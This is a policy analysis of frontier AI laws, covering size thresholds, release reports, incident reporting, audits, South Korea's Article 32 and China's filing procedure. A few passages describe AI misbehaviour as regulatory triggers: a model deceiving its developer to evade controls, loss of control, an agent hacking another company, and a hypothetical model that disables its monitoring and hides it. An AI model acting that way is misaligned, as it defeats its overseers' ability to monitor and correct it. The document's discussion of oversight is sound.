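| AI spending | No test | At least $1 billion | Over $1 billion |
| How the tests combine | Revenue only | Revenue **and** spending | Revenue **or** spending |
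| Period | Previous calendar year | Previous 36 months, recalculated monthly | One year |
| Upper tier | None | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion spending | None |

California's revenue threshold of $500 million a year is about thirty times the FRONTIER Act's, which is $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year. The tests also differ in which revenue they count. A supermarket chain with $600 million in sales that trained one frontier model for $200 million would be a large developer under California's law, but Anthropic's test would not cover it unless it also earned more than $500 million from AI. According to *More on SB 53*, around 9,100 US companies have sales above $500 million, but nearly all of them will probably license a model rather than train one.

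Political bargaining shaped at least one of these thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold in July 2025 to avoid overburdening startups. By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million in response to opposition, according to the committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic's proposed threshold also rose. Its earlier proposal set cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land.

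The other two tests may change again. One of the FRONTIER Act's co-authors was reworking it in November. Anthropic has turned its framework into a draft federal bill, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will revise the draft. However, the complaint was about how hard it would be to stop a dangerous model, not about company size.

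### Three invented firms

Suppose the companies Alder, Birch and Cedar have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Their revenue and spending are spread evenly over three years, all the revenue comes from AI, and all the spending counts under each test.

- **Alder** is a research laboratory with rich investors. It has earned $30 million in total and spent $4.5 billion.
- **Birch** builds cheaply and sells well. It earns $600 million a year and has spent only $300 million in total.
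- **Cedar** is one of the giants. It has earned $12 billion and spent $15 billion.

| Firm | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Not large | Not large | Covered |
| Birch | Large | Not large | Covered |
| Cedar | Large | Very large | Covered |

Alder has spent four and a half times the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold, but it does not count as large because its revenue is $20 million too low. California's test ignores spending, so Alder is not large there either. Anthropic's test covers Alder because Alder spends $1.5 billion a year. Birch's revenue of $1.8 billion over the 36 months is far above what the FRONTIER Act requires, but its spending is less than a third of the required amount. Firms that are not large can still have duties, and in California both firms would owe at least the basic release report.

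If the FRONTIER Act used "or" instead of "and", its lower tier would cover Alder through spending and Birch through revenue, but neither would reach the upper tier. If Anthropic's framework used "and", it would still cover Cedar but not Alder or Birch. The choice of word doesn't affect Cedar, or any company far above every threshold.

A drafter who changed "and" to "or" would also have to raise the revenue figure, perhaps to something near California's. With "and", the $50 million test does little more than exclude companies without a real business, but with "or" it would cover almost anyone who sells access to a frontier model, including a small company with $20 million in annual sales.

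Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That is a good argument for tiers and could justify lighter duties for Birch, but it doesn't explain why Alder should escape the heavier ones. A company with few customers may expose fewer people to its model, but somebody can still steal the model, or it can escape. For catastrophic risk, "or" seems the better choice.

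The accounting period matters because AI companies can grow quickly. Suppose a frontier developer's revenue rises from $100 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028. California would treat it as small throughout 2028 and as large only from January 2029, by which time it might have released several models. The FRONTIER Act reassesses company size every month. If Alder began selling $5 million of services a month, and none of its old revenue dropped out of the 36-month window, it would become large on the first day of the sixth month. After the act's initial grace period, it would then have 90 days to publish a safety framework.

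Dollar thresholds also become outdated. Inflation and industry growth push more companies over a fixed threshold, while cheaper training lets a developer build a dangerous model without reaching a spending threshold. Anthropic's proposal would adjust its revenue threshold for inflation and have an agency review the criteria every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them, as with the compute threshold. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the bill's instruction to set thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, since covering them might require lowering a threshold.

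### Would firms stay just below the line?

Critics of size thresholds predict that companies will stay just below them. *More on SB 53* warns of "cliff effects" that distort firms' growth, and cites a French threshold of fifty employees. Avoidance would produce a surplus of firms just below the threshold and a shortage just above it. France has enough small firms for this pattern to be visible, but the US frontier has only five to ten companies, too few to distinguish avoidance from chance in this way. The French example is therefore a reason to suspect avoidance, but weak evidence that AI developers will do the same.

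The incentive to stay below a threshold also depends on the cost of crossing it. Suppose a developer with $490 million in revenue could grow by 40% next year and keeps a quarter of each extra dollar as profit. Staying below California's threshold would cost it more than $45 million in profit. Complying with the duties would probably cost far less, because California accepts a report that forms part of a larger safety document and, according to the statute's findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. Heavier duties, or a government power to halt a release, would give companies more reason to stay below a threshold.

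Avoiding a threshold on paper costs a company less than giving up sales. A company might move a large contract from December to January to keep one calendar year's revenue under $500 million. This would work in California for a year, but it would be much less useful against a threshold based on a 36-month total. A company might also reclassify its spending. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by counting AI development costs regardless of how the company treats them for tax or financial reporting. One drawback is that it also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer at $980 million could cross the threshold by spending another $20 million on testing its models.

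Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss whether a developer could evade the threshold by dividing its research among several companies, each below the limit. They argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, in labour law and banking for example, and that a sham would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both add up the figures of a developer and its affiliates. Read literally, however, the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate covers only control through an intermediary, so a subsidiary that the developer owns directly might not count. This is probably a drafting slip, and California's wording, which covers both direct and indirect control, would correct it.

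Neither definition covers a company that pays for a model without controlling the developer. Cedar could take a minority stake in a young laboratory, pay in advance for exclusive use of its next model, and let the laboratory train it. The laboratory would be the frontier developer, and only its own revenue and spending would count. Unlike a sham subsidiary, such a deal could have ordinary commercial reasons. *More on SB 53* mentions outsourcing to exempt firms as a general weakness of size thresholds.

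## Reports published at release: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require a developer that meets the US thresholds to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model, but the developer doesn't have to wait for anyone to read the report. This is the weakest of the binding duties. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever it is based, which in effect means every major developer.

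### What California requires

California's statute *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include the capability thresholds it uses to identify potentially catastrophic models, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased weights. They also include the risk from the company's own use of a model, such as the risk that the model circumvents oversight.

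The statute requires a company to describe its approach, but it doesn't set the capability thresholds, prescribe a test or fix a level of risk at which the company must hold a model back. One company could promise to test its models for help with biological weapons every week and another once a year, and both would comply. A company must keep the promises it makes, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million if it skips a test that its framework requires.

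The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore drop a test from its framework on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and explain the change on 31 March. The statute doesn't settle whether the old version still binds the company in the meantime, and a company accused of a breach would argue that it doesn't.

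Developers that already publish a system card with each new model may be able to meet the transparency report requirement by adding a few paragraphs to it. Developers must publish another report when they release a "substantially modified" version, but large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial enough. A company that defines minor changes broadly could change a model for months without reporting again.

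**Internal use.** California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may read. These are the only routine documents from which the state could learn about a model before its release. The statute doesn't specify their contents, so a company need not name each model or attach test results. The company also only has to summarize assessments it has made, and it largely decides when to make them.

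**Incidents.** A frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
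- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the country and nobody was hurt, California's law would not require the developer to report the theft, but the EU Code would require a signatory to do so.

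Break-ins by AI agents fit the list almost as badly. An agent that hacks into another company triggers a report only if someone is hurt, the harm is catastrophic, or the agent deceived its own developer as the fourth item describes. Lawyers could have disputed whether the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 met that last condition. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked for advice on widening the definition to cover loss-of-control incidents like this one, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

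A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the removed text for five years, and that text may become evidence in a later lawsuit.

The Attorney General can seek penalties from a large developer for a missing document, an unreported incident, a breach of the framework, or a materially false or misleading statement. A false or misleading statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A company would have a defence if it wrongly but reasonably believed that its filters worked, but not if its own tests had shown them failing.

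### One model from training to launch

California requires developers to publish the release report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. To see how much warning that gives, suppose a large developer sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter and releases a new model on 24 June 2027.

| Date | Event | What California knows about the model | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
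| 5 April | Training ends | Nothing | Nothing |
| 20 April | Staff start using the model to write code | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10 May | Tests show that it can exploit unknown software flaws | Nothing | Nothing |
| 12 June | The company discovers that the model disabled its monitoring and hid this, which qualifies as an incident | Nothing | Nothing |
| 24 June | Release | The contents of the public report | Basic facts and summaries of the risk assessments |
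| 27 June | Deadline for the incident report | The incident | Nothing more |
| 30 June | Internal-use summary | The company's summary of risk from internal use | Nothing more |

The developer may tell the state or the public earlier but doesn't have to. On this timetable, California learns about the incident three days after customers get the model, and receives the internal-use summary three days after that. If training had ended in January, the developer might have mentioned the model in its 31 March summary, twelve weeks before launch. How much warning the state gets depends on when in the quarter the model is released and on the reporting schedule, which the developer can choose as long as the schedule is reasonable.

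The release report is therefore pre-release reporting mainly in name, because nobody outside the company gets time to act on it before the model is out. An official who wanted to warn software makers about the model's hacking ability could start only when the first users got access to it.

The duty can still affect what happens before launch. A company that must summarise its assessments on 24 June has a reason to carry them out in May. Its framework must also describe how it reviews them when deciding whether to deploy. Those deciding know that rivals, journalists and the Attorney General will read the summary. This should discourage careless releases, but it probably won't deter a company that has convinced itself its model is safe.

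Some developers also give more notice than the law requires. OpenAI announced its preliminary finding about Astra's hacking ability 27 days before it began releasing the model, although SB 53 did not require this. Another developer with the same finding could have withheld it until release, unless it had promised otherwise in its own framework.

### What New York changes

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

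The most important remaining difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives as 72 hours. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces the definition of an incident, which also includes a model deceiving its developer. In the example above, if the 72 hours ran from discovery, the developer would have to report the incident to New York by 15 June, nine days before launch, so a fast incident deadline can give a state more warning than a release report.

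New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Developers must register with the state. The office can write detailed rules, and it shares enforcement with the state's Attorney General. California's Office of Emergency Services has a much narrower power under SB 53, which is to designate federal incident-reporting rules that developers may follow instead of the state's. If transparency reports were too vague to be useful, New York's office could presumably try to fix this by regulation, whereas California would need a new statute. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been tested in practice.

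### What Illinois adds

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It largely copies California's and New York's laws and uses New York's 72-hour deadline, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies it as the first state law with this audit requirement.

National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the act's audit requirements. From 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of becoming a large developer, a company must retain an auditor with demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version of it, and send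 the results to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the Illinois act applies in 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits and certain other duties following a year later. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says almost all the duties, including release reports and incident reports, start in 2028. On that reading, developers' only duties in 2027 are to file a yearly statement covering details such as ownership and points of contact, and to make no false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. Either way, a developer that releases a model in mid-2027 will have to publish a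 report under the California and New York laws.

In Illinois, auditors check whether a company followed the act and its own framework. A competent auditor should notice if the company skipped a test it promised in the framework. But a company that promised only one weak test can run it, pass the audit and release a dangerous model.

### The first year in California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In February, the Office of Emergency Services had contact details on its website but still had no official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Senator Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, said that month that it was too early to judge the results (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

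The major developers had already published frameworks, so the law's first effect on them was to make existing promises enforceable. OpenAI published its compliance document in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and designed it to match the requirements of all three states.

John Bailey concludes in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The speed of change is a good reason not to write a particular virology test into a statute, but it doesn't explain why a state should let the same company choose the test, set the passing score and do the checking.

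*Trust but Verify*, the November study by researchers from the Carnegie Endowment, GovAI and other institutions, is also broadly favourable to SB 53. It describes the law as a critical first step that lets companies design their own risk management and government bodies verify their claims. But it finds that California needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

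The study treats several basic choices as part of the law's early implementation, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. So more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, California was still working out how to use the information it had asked for. Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These moves are relevant when weighing the study's support for trusting developers, though they don't make its findings wrong.

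California's official record will still contain little detail for a while. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must publish one of whistleblowers' reports. Both summaries will be anonymised and combine several cases, so readers may learn how many incidents developers reported but not which companies were involved. Lawsuits would also be a poor measure of compliance, because the Attorney General can sue only over failures that come to light.

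### Promises that nobody checks

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that because SB 53 doesn't require independent verification of developers' claims, the state will probably enforce it only in egregious cases. The paper also argues that the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk, and could abandon any commitment by publishing a new version.

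The complaint about verification is well founded. SB 53 does not specifically empower the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services to inspect a model or demand the tests behind a summary. The Attorney General can sue over a false statement, but must first find out that it is false. If a developer reports that its model failed to design a pathogen, the published summary may look the same whether the testers spent an afternoon or three months trying.

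Employees could fill part of the gap. The statute forbids retaliation against certain staff who report a serious danger or a breach, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates for the person who used it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a falsified test while fixing a server would probably not qualify. "Illusion" goes too far, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, but an engineer who has to ask a lawyer which law applies may decide not to report.

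The critics are right that the law permits a weak framework, but they overstate how easily a company can drop a promise, because it must publish a justification that customers, investors and reporters can read. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act for requiring reasonable safety protocols, but the final version requires the same frameworks as California does.

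An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to tech industry lobbying. OpenAI later endorsed the Illinois law, which requires audits, so at least one large developer now regards them as tolerable.

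### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The laws regulate who may do an audit if a developer wants one or another law requires one, but neither law requires an AI developer to hire an auditor.

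Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes a two-tier framework. Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029, anyone in California must register with the state's Government Operations Agency before selling or conducting an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or take a job where a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible for its subject at the audited company. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

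SB 813 creates a voluntary upper tier of state-credentialed "independent verification organizations". Developers have some reason to use an auditor even when they are not required to, because under one of the new laws an audit can help reduce their legal liability for harm. That incentive is probably strongest for companies that expect to do well in an audit. A developer with weak safeguards might avoid one because a plaintiff's lawyer could find the report.

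Auditors will find it difficult to stay independent even with these rules. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports Bauer-Kahan's point that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. An auditor that earns most of its income from three or four frontier developers can't easily afford to lose one of them. Illinois forbids financial conflicts, but the company still chooses and hires the auditor. A state could reduce the pressure by assigning auditors itself and collecting their fees from developers, but it would need staff who can judge how good an auditor is.

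Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. In it, he also asked experts whether companies should have their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified, and whether verification organisations should work inside the laboratories. The resulting recommendations came on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown.

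These proposals would address both complaints about SB 53. Auditors would measure companies against the state's standards instead of the companies' own promises, and with testing during training, someone outside the company would learn about a dangerous model well before its launch. None of this is law yet, and the decision about which parts become law may fall to Newsom's successor. The state would also have to write the standards, choosing tests and passing scores that developers can dispute.

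### Too much burden, or forced speech

Other critics think these laws already demand too much. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in technology startups, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, impose costs in other states that far outweigh their local benefits. It bases this argument on the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how much a state may burden interstate trade even where Congress has not legislated. It adds that such bills burden small developers with no ties to the state.

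The last part of this argument applies poorly to SB 53. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model doesn't become a frontier developer, and a small company that trains its own model above the threshold has to publish only basic facts at release. The cost to a large developer is more significant if the law requires a yearly audit, but that developer earns more than $500 million a year. Whether the benefits justify the cost depends largely on whether the reports prevent any harm, and one year of publication isn't enough to show that.

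California, New York and Illinois have so far copied one another closely on frontier models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls their definitions, requirements and enforcement nearly identical. A developer could prepare one framework and one release report, report every incident within 72 hours, and have little left to adapt apart from the Illinois audit. SB 53 also bars California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, warned Congress about a confusing patchwork of state and local proposals. That fear is reasonable for AI law in general, and the three states' frontier laws may also diverge if New York's office writes detailed rules and California adopts its experts' recommendations.

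Another objection, based on the First Amendment, is that a state compels speech when it makes a company publish an assessment of how its product might kill people. US courts generally allow states to require factual and uncontroversial statements about a product, such as a list of ingredients, but they are stricter when a state demands opinions on contested subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

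A model's release date and supported languages are plainly facts, but a summary of its catastrophic risks is harder to classify because it includes both test results and a judgement about what they mean. Defenders of SB 53 can reply that the law doesn't dictate the conclusion, because the company chooses its methods, reports what it found and may redact sensitive details. Each company also writes its own framework, which is the feature critics of weak verification dislike most, but it helps the law against a free-speech challenge. A state that prescribed which dangers a public report must discuss, and in what terms, would get more comparable reports, but its law would be more vulnerable to such a challenge.

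## Reports filed with a government: South Korea and China

South Korea and China both legally require AI companies to send safety information to a government authority. South Korea's requirement applies only to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and in January 2026 the responsible ministry said no model in the world met the criteria. China's requirement has no compute or capability threshold, and hundreds of services have gone through its procedure.

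### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, according to FPF's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of the Act promotes the AI industry. Article 32 contains the duty on powerful models, an Enforcement Decree sets the compute threshold, and a notice from the Ministry of Science and ICT is meant to explain how companies must comply. The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, sent the ministry its comments.

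Lawyers disagree about what triggers the duty. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes 10^26 FLOP as enough by itself, while ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists it as one of several criteria that a model must meet together. ZwillGen's reading is almost certainly correct, because the ministry gave the same one the day before the Act took effect, as ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* (2026) reports. In BSA's wording, the duty applies only if all three of these are true:

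- the cumulative compute used to train the AI is at least 10^26 FLOP, the figure American law already used;
- the AI uses the most advanced technology;
- it poses a risk of widespread and significant impact on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The confusion probably arose because the Act left the details to the Decree. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, which summarises the Act, mentions only a compute threshold. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* shows that the draft Decree of September 2025 added criteria on technology and risk, which the minister would set. Even BSA lists the three joint conditions twice but then writes that any AI above 10^26 FLOP is covered.

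Because the law covers only models that use the most advanced technology, it won't cover more and more ordinary models as training runs grow. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP might meet that condition in 2026 but not in 2029. But since a model must meet all three conditions, the law still exempts small, dangerous models. It is also less predictable than a compute threshold alone, because a developer can't be sure whether the ministry will consider the finished model advanced or risky enough.

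### What a covered developer must file

A covered developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle, set up a system for managing safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. BSA mentions no deadline tied to release and no waiting period in its account of Article 32 and the draft notice, so the minister might receive the results before or after the model's release.

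The draft notice counts "any training-related computation", including data preparation and fine-tuning, but lets a developer leave out computation that made no substantial contribution to the AI's capabilities. It also places the full duty on a company that brings an AI within scope through a "substantial modification". BSA complains that the draft defines neither term.

Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 3 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the modification is substantial and the other two conditions hold, the company must meet all the obligations in Article 32, and the original developer has none of them. The same company would not be a frontier developer under California's law, because it used only 3 × 10^25 FLOP itself.

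BSA argues that the second company can't assess risks from a training process it never saw, and that its duties should cover only the risks its own changes create. The first point is fair about records of the original training. But under BSA's proposal, nobody would have to report risks already in the original model. A better rule would require the second company to test the finished model as a whole, which it can do without the original training data.

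### Reporting incidents within a day

The draft notice also requires three reports on each safety incident. A company must file the first within 24 hours of learning of the incident. It must then report on its initial response within 7 days of filing the first report, and on the outcome within 15 days of that filing. The last report must cover the cause, the scale of the harm, the follow-up measures and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

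The gap between the 24-hour deadline and rules elsewhere is smaller than BSA suggests. BSA calls the deadline out of step with the EU and California, where it says the usual limit is 15 days. The EU figure comes from the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models allows two days for the worst disruption of infrastructure, and New York allows 72 hours.

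BSA has a stronger case against the 15-day limit for the final report. Finding out what caused an incident can take longer than that, and the EU Code allows 60 days after the incident is resolved. A company rushing to meet the deadline might send the ministry a confident explanation that later turns out to be wrong.

BSA also wants the first deadline to start only once a company has confirmed that a reportable incident occurred. That would give the most time to companies that investigate slowly. The EU Code requires a report when a company reasonably suspects an incident, and a short first notice labelled as a suspicion takes little effort.

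The definition of an incident needs more work. It covers cases where a malfunction or similar cause infringes someone's life, body or fundamental rights, and BSA points out that the rights in South Korea's constitution include privacy, property and freedom of occupation. If a chatbot wrongly told an employer that an applicant had a criminal record, and the employer rejected her, the chatbot's developer might have to report the error within a day. A model with millions of users could produce such errors constantly, and the ministry would have to find the serious incidents among them. BSA would limit reports to harms such as death, serious injury and major property damage. This would keep the number of reports manageable but exclude grave violations of rights, which a test based on severity could include.

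### Foreign developers, fines and the grace period

Most developers near 10^26 FLOP are American, so the reporting duty has to reach companies abroad to be effective. According to the US government's International Trade Administration, a foreign AI company without an address or office in South Korea may have to appoint a domestic representative. The Decree requires one if the company has worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in South Korea. The representative submits the Article 32 results, and the ministry can hold the representative responsible within the country. The requirement works because large developers want to keep doing business in South Korea.

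BSA (2025) asked the ministry to base the revenue test on Korean sales. A company with large sales elsewhere and very few Korean customers would then escape the rule. That seems reasonable for an ordinary software firm, but it makes less sense for the developer of a dangerous model, because the danger doesn't depend on how many Koreans pay for it.

South Korea's fines are small, at up to 30 million won (about $20,000), while California's maximum is about fifty times as high. The Korean fines apply to three breaches: failing to tell users in advance about certain uses of AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying an order from the ministry. Failing to file under Article 32 is not one of the three. According to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, the ministry would first have to order the developer to comply, and could fine it only for disobeying that order.

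The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year. Until 22 January 2027 or later, it will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. Companies must therefore still comply during the grace period, though they run little risk if they do not.

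### Does any model qualify?

At a press briefing on 20 January 2026, the ministry's head of AI policy, Kim Kyung-man, said that no AI in South Korea or abroad met the criteria and that the duty was a precaution against future systems (ZDNet Korea, *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐*, 2026). Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung described Article 32 as a provision for "superintelligence-level" AI that the leading companies had yet to build, and said that no superintelligent AI of around 10^26 FLOP existed (ZDNet Korea, *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다*, 2026).

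If Ryu meant that no model had reached 10^26 FLOP, he was probably wrong. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok-3 was well above that, though xAI had not confirmed a figure. Kim's statement could still be true if the ministry thought Grok-3 did not meet the technology or risk condition. In that case the ministry reads those conditions very strictly, since Grok-3 was among the most capable models when it was released. Alternatively, the ministry may not have accepted outside estimates of compute, in which case the law depends on developers to report their own models.

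More capable models have appeared since January, and Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that the government expected models to exceed the threshold. But in August 2026 BSA still described Article 32 as something its members would have to prepare for, which suggests that the ministry had not yet applied it to any of them. A week later, OpenAI determined that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which would probably make it advanced and risky enough to qualify if any model is.

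The Act's other main category, *high-impact AI*, depends on how a company uses a system, not on the compute used to train it. It covers ten areas, including energy, medical care, hiring and loan decisions. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system could fall into both categories. In practice, this category also covers almost no systems, because the ministry excludes those in which a person makes the final decision. At the January briefing, the only likely example it gave was a fully self-driving vehicle. Companies can ask the ministry whether their system counts, but 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026) reports only about ten requests by September. The ministry had estimated that the Act as a whole covered about 1,800 companies, according to SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥*.

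### Too strict or too weak

Industry groups criticised the law as too burdensome before it had applied to anyone. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, called compute thresholds blunt and argued for overseeing performance instead of "process-heavy reporting". Performance is closer to what matters, but a regulator still can't judge it unless developers test their models and report the results. CCIA (2025), a US technology industry association, wanted more precise definitions, and BSA's comments on the draft notice support this objection more than the others.

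Civil society groups made the opposite complaint, describing the draft Decree as almost no regulation at all, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, called the law "all roar, no bite" in an opinion piece for IAPP. The evidence so far supports these critics on frontier models, since the duty for such models applies to nobody and therefore imposes little burden and produces no information.

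The ministry responded to industry with the grace period, a confidential advice desk and, in March 2026, a working group to review the Act. BSA, a member, expects the group to consider whether compute is still a suitable criterion, and wants the ministry to postpone the safety notice until the review ends. Waiting would spare companies from preparing twice, but Article 32 has been in force since January, and without the notice a developer that wants to comply doesn't know what the ministry expects it to send.

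The government is unlikely to make the law much stricter soon. In September 2026, after calls in the United States to slow AI development, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that a country trying to catch up was in a different position from one already ahead. 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*, quotes him as wanting both bold acceleration and brakes that work properly. Article 32 is the brake he has for the most powerful models.

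### China's filing before launch

China's reporting duty depends on the kind of service a company offers. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning it could influence what people think or bring them together to act. Officials interpret this phrase broadly enough to cover most public chatbots.

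A small company's chatbot built on a model trained with 10^23 FLOP therefore has to go through the procedure. The measures exempt technology that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a model trained with a thousand times as much compute is exempt if its developer uses it only for research.

The procedure has four main steps:

1. The company tests its training data and its model's answers, and writes a safety assessment.
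2. It sends the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with details of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model themselves.
4. The national office carries out its own review and, if satisfied, adds the service to a public list and gives it a filing number.

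A company that builds an app on a model that has already completed this process usually needs only a simpler local registration. Providers have up to ten working days after launch to submit a separate algorithm filing, an online form describing how the service works.

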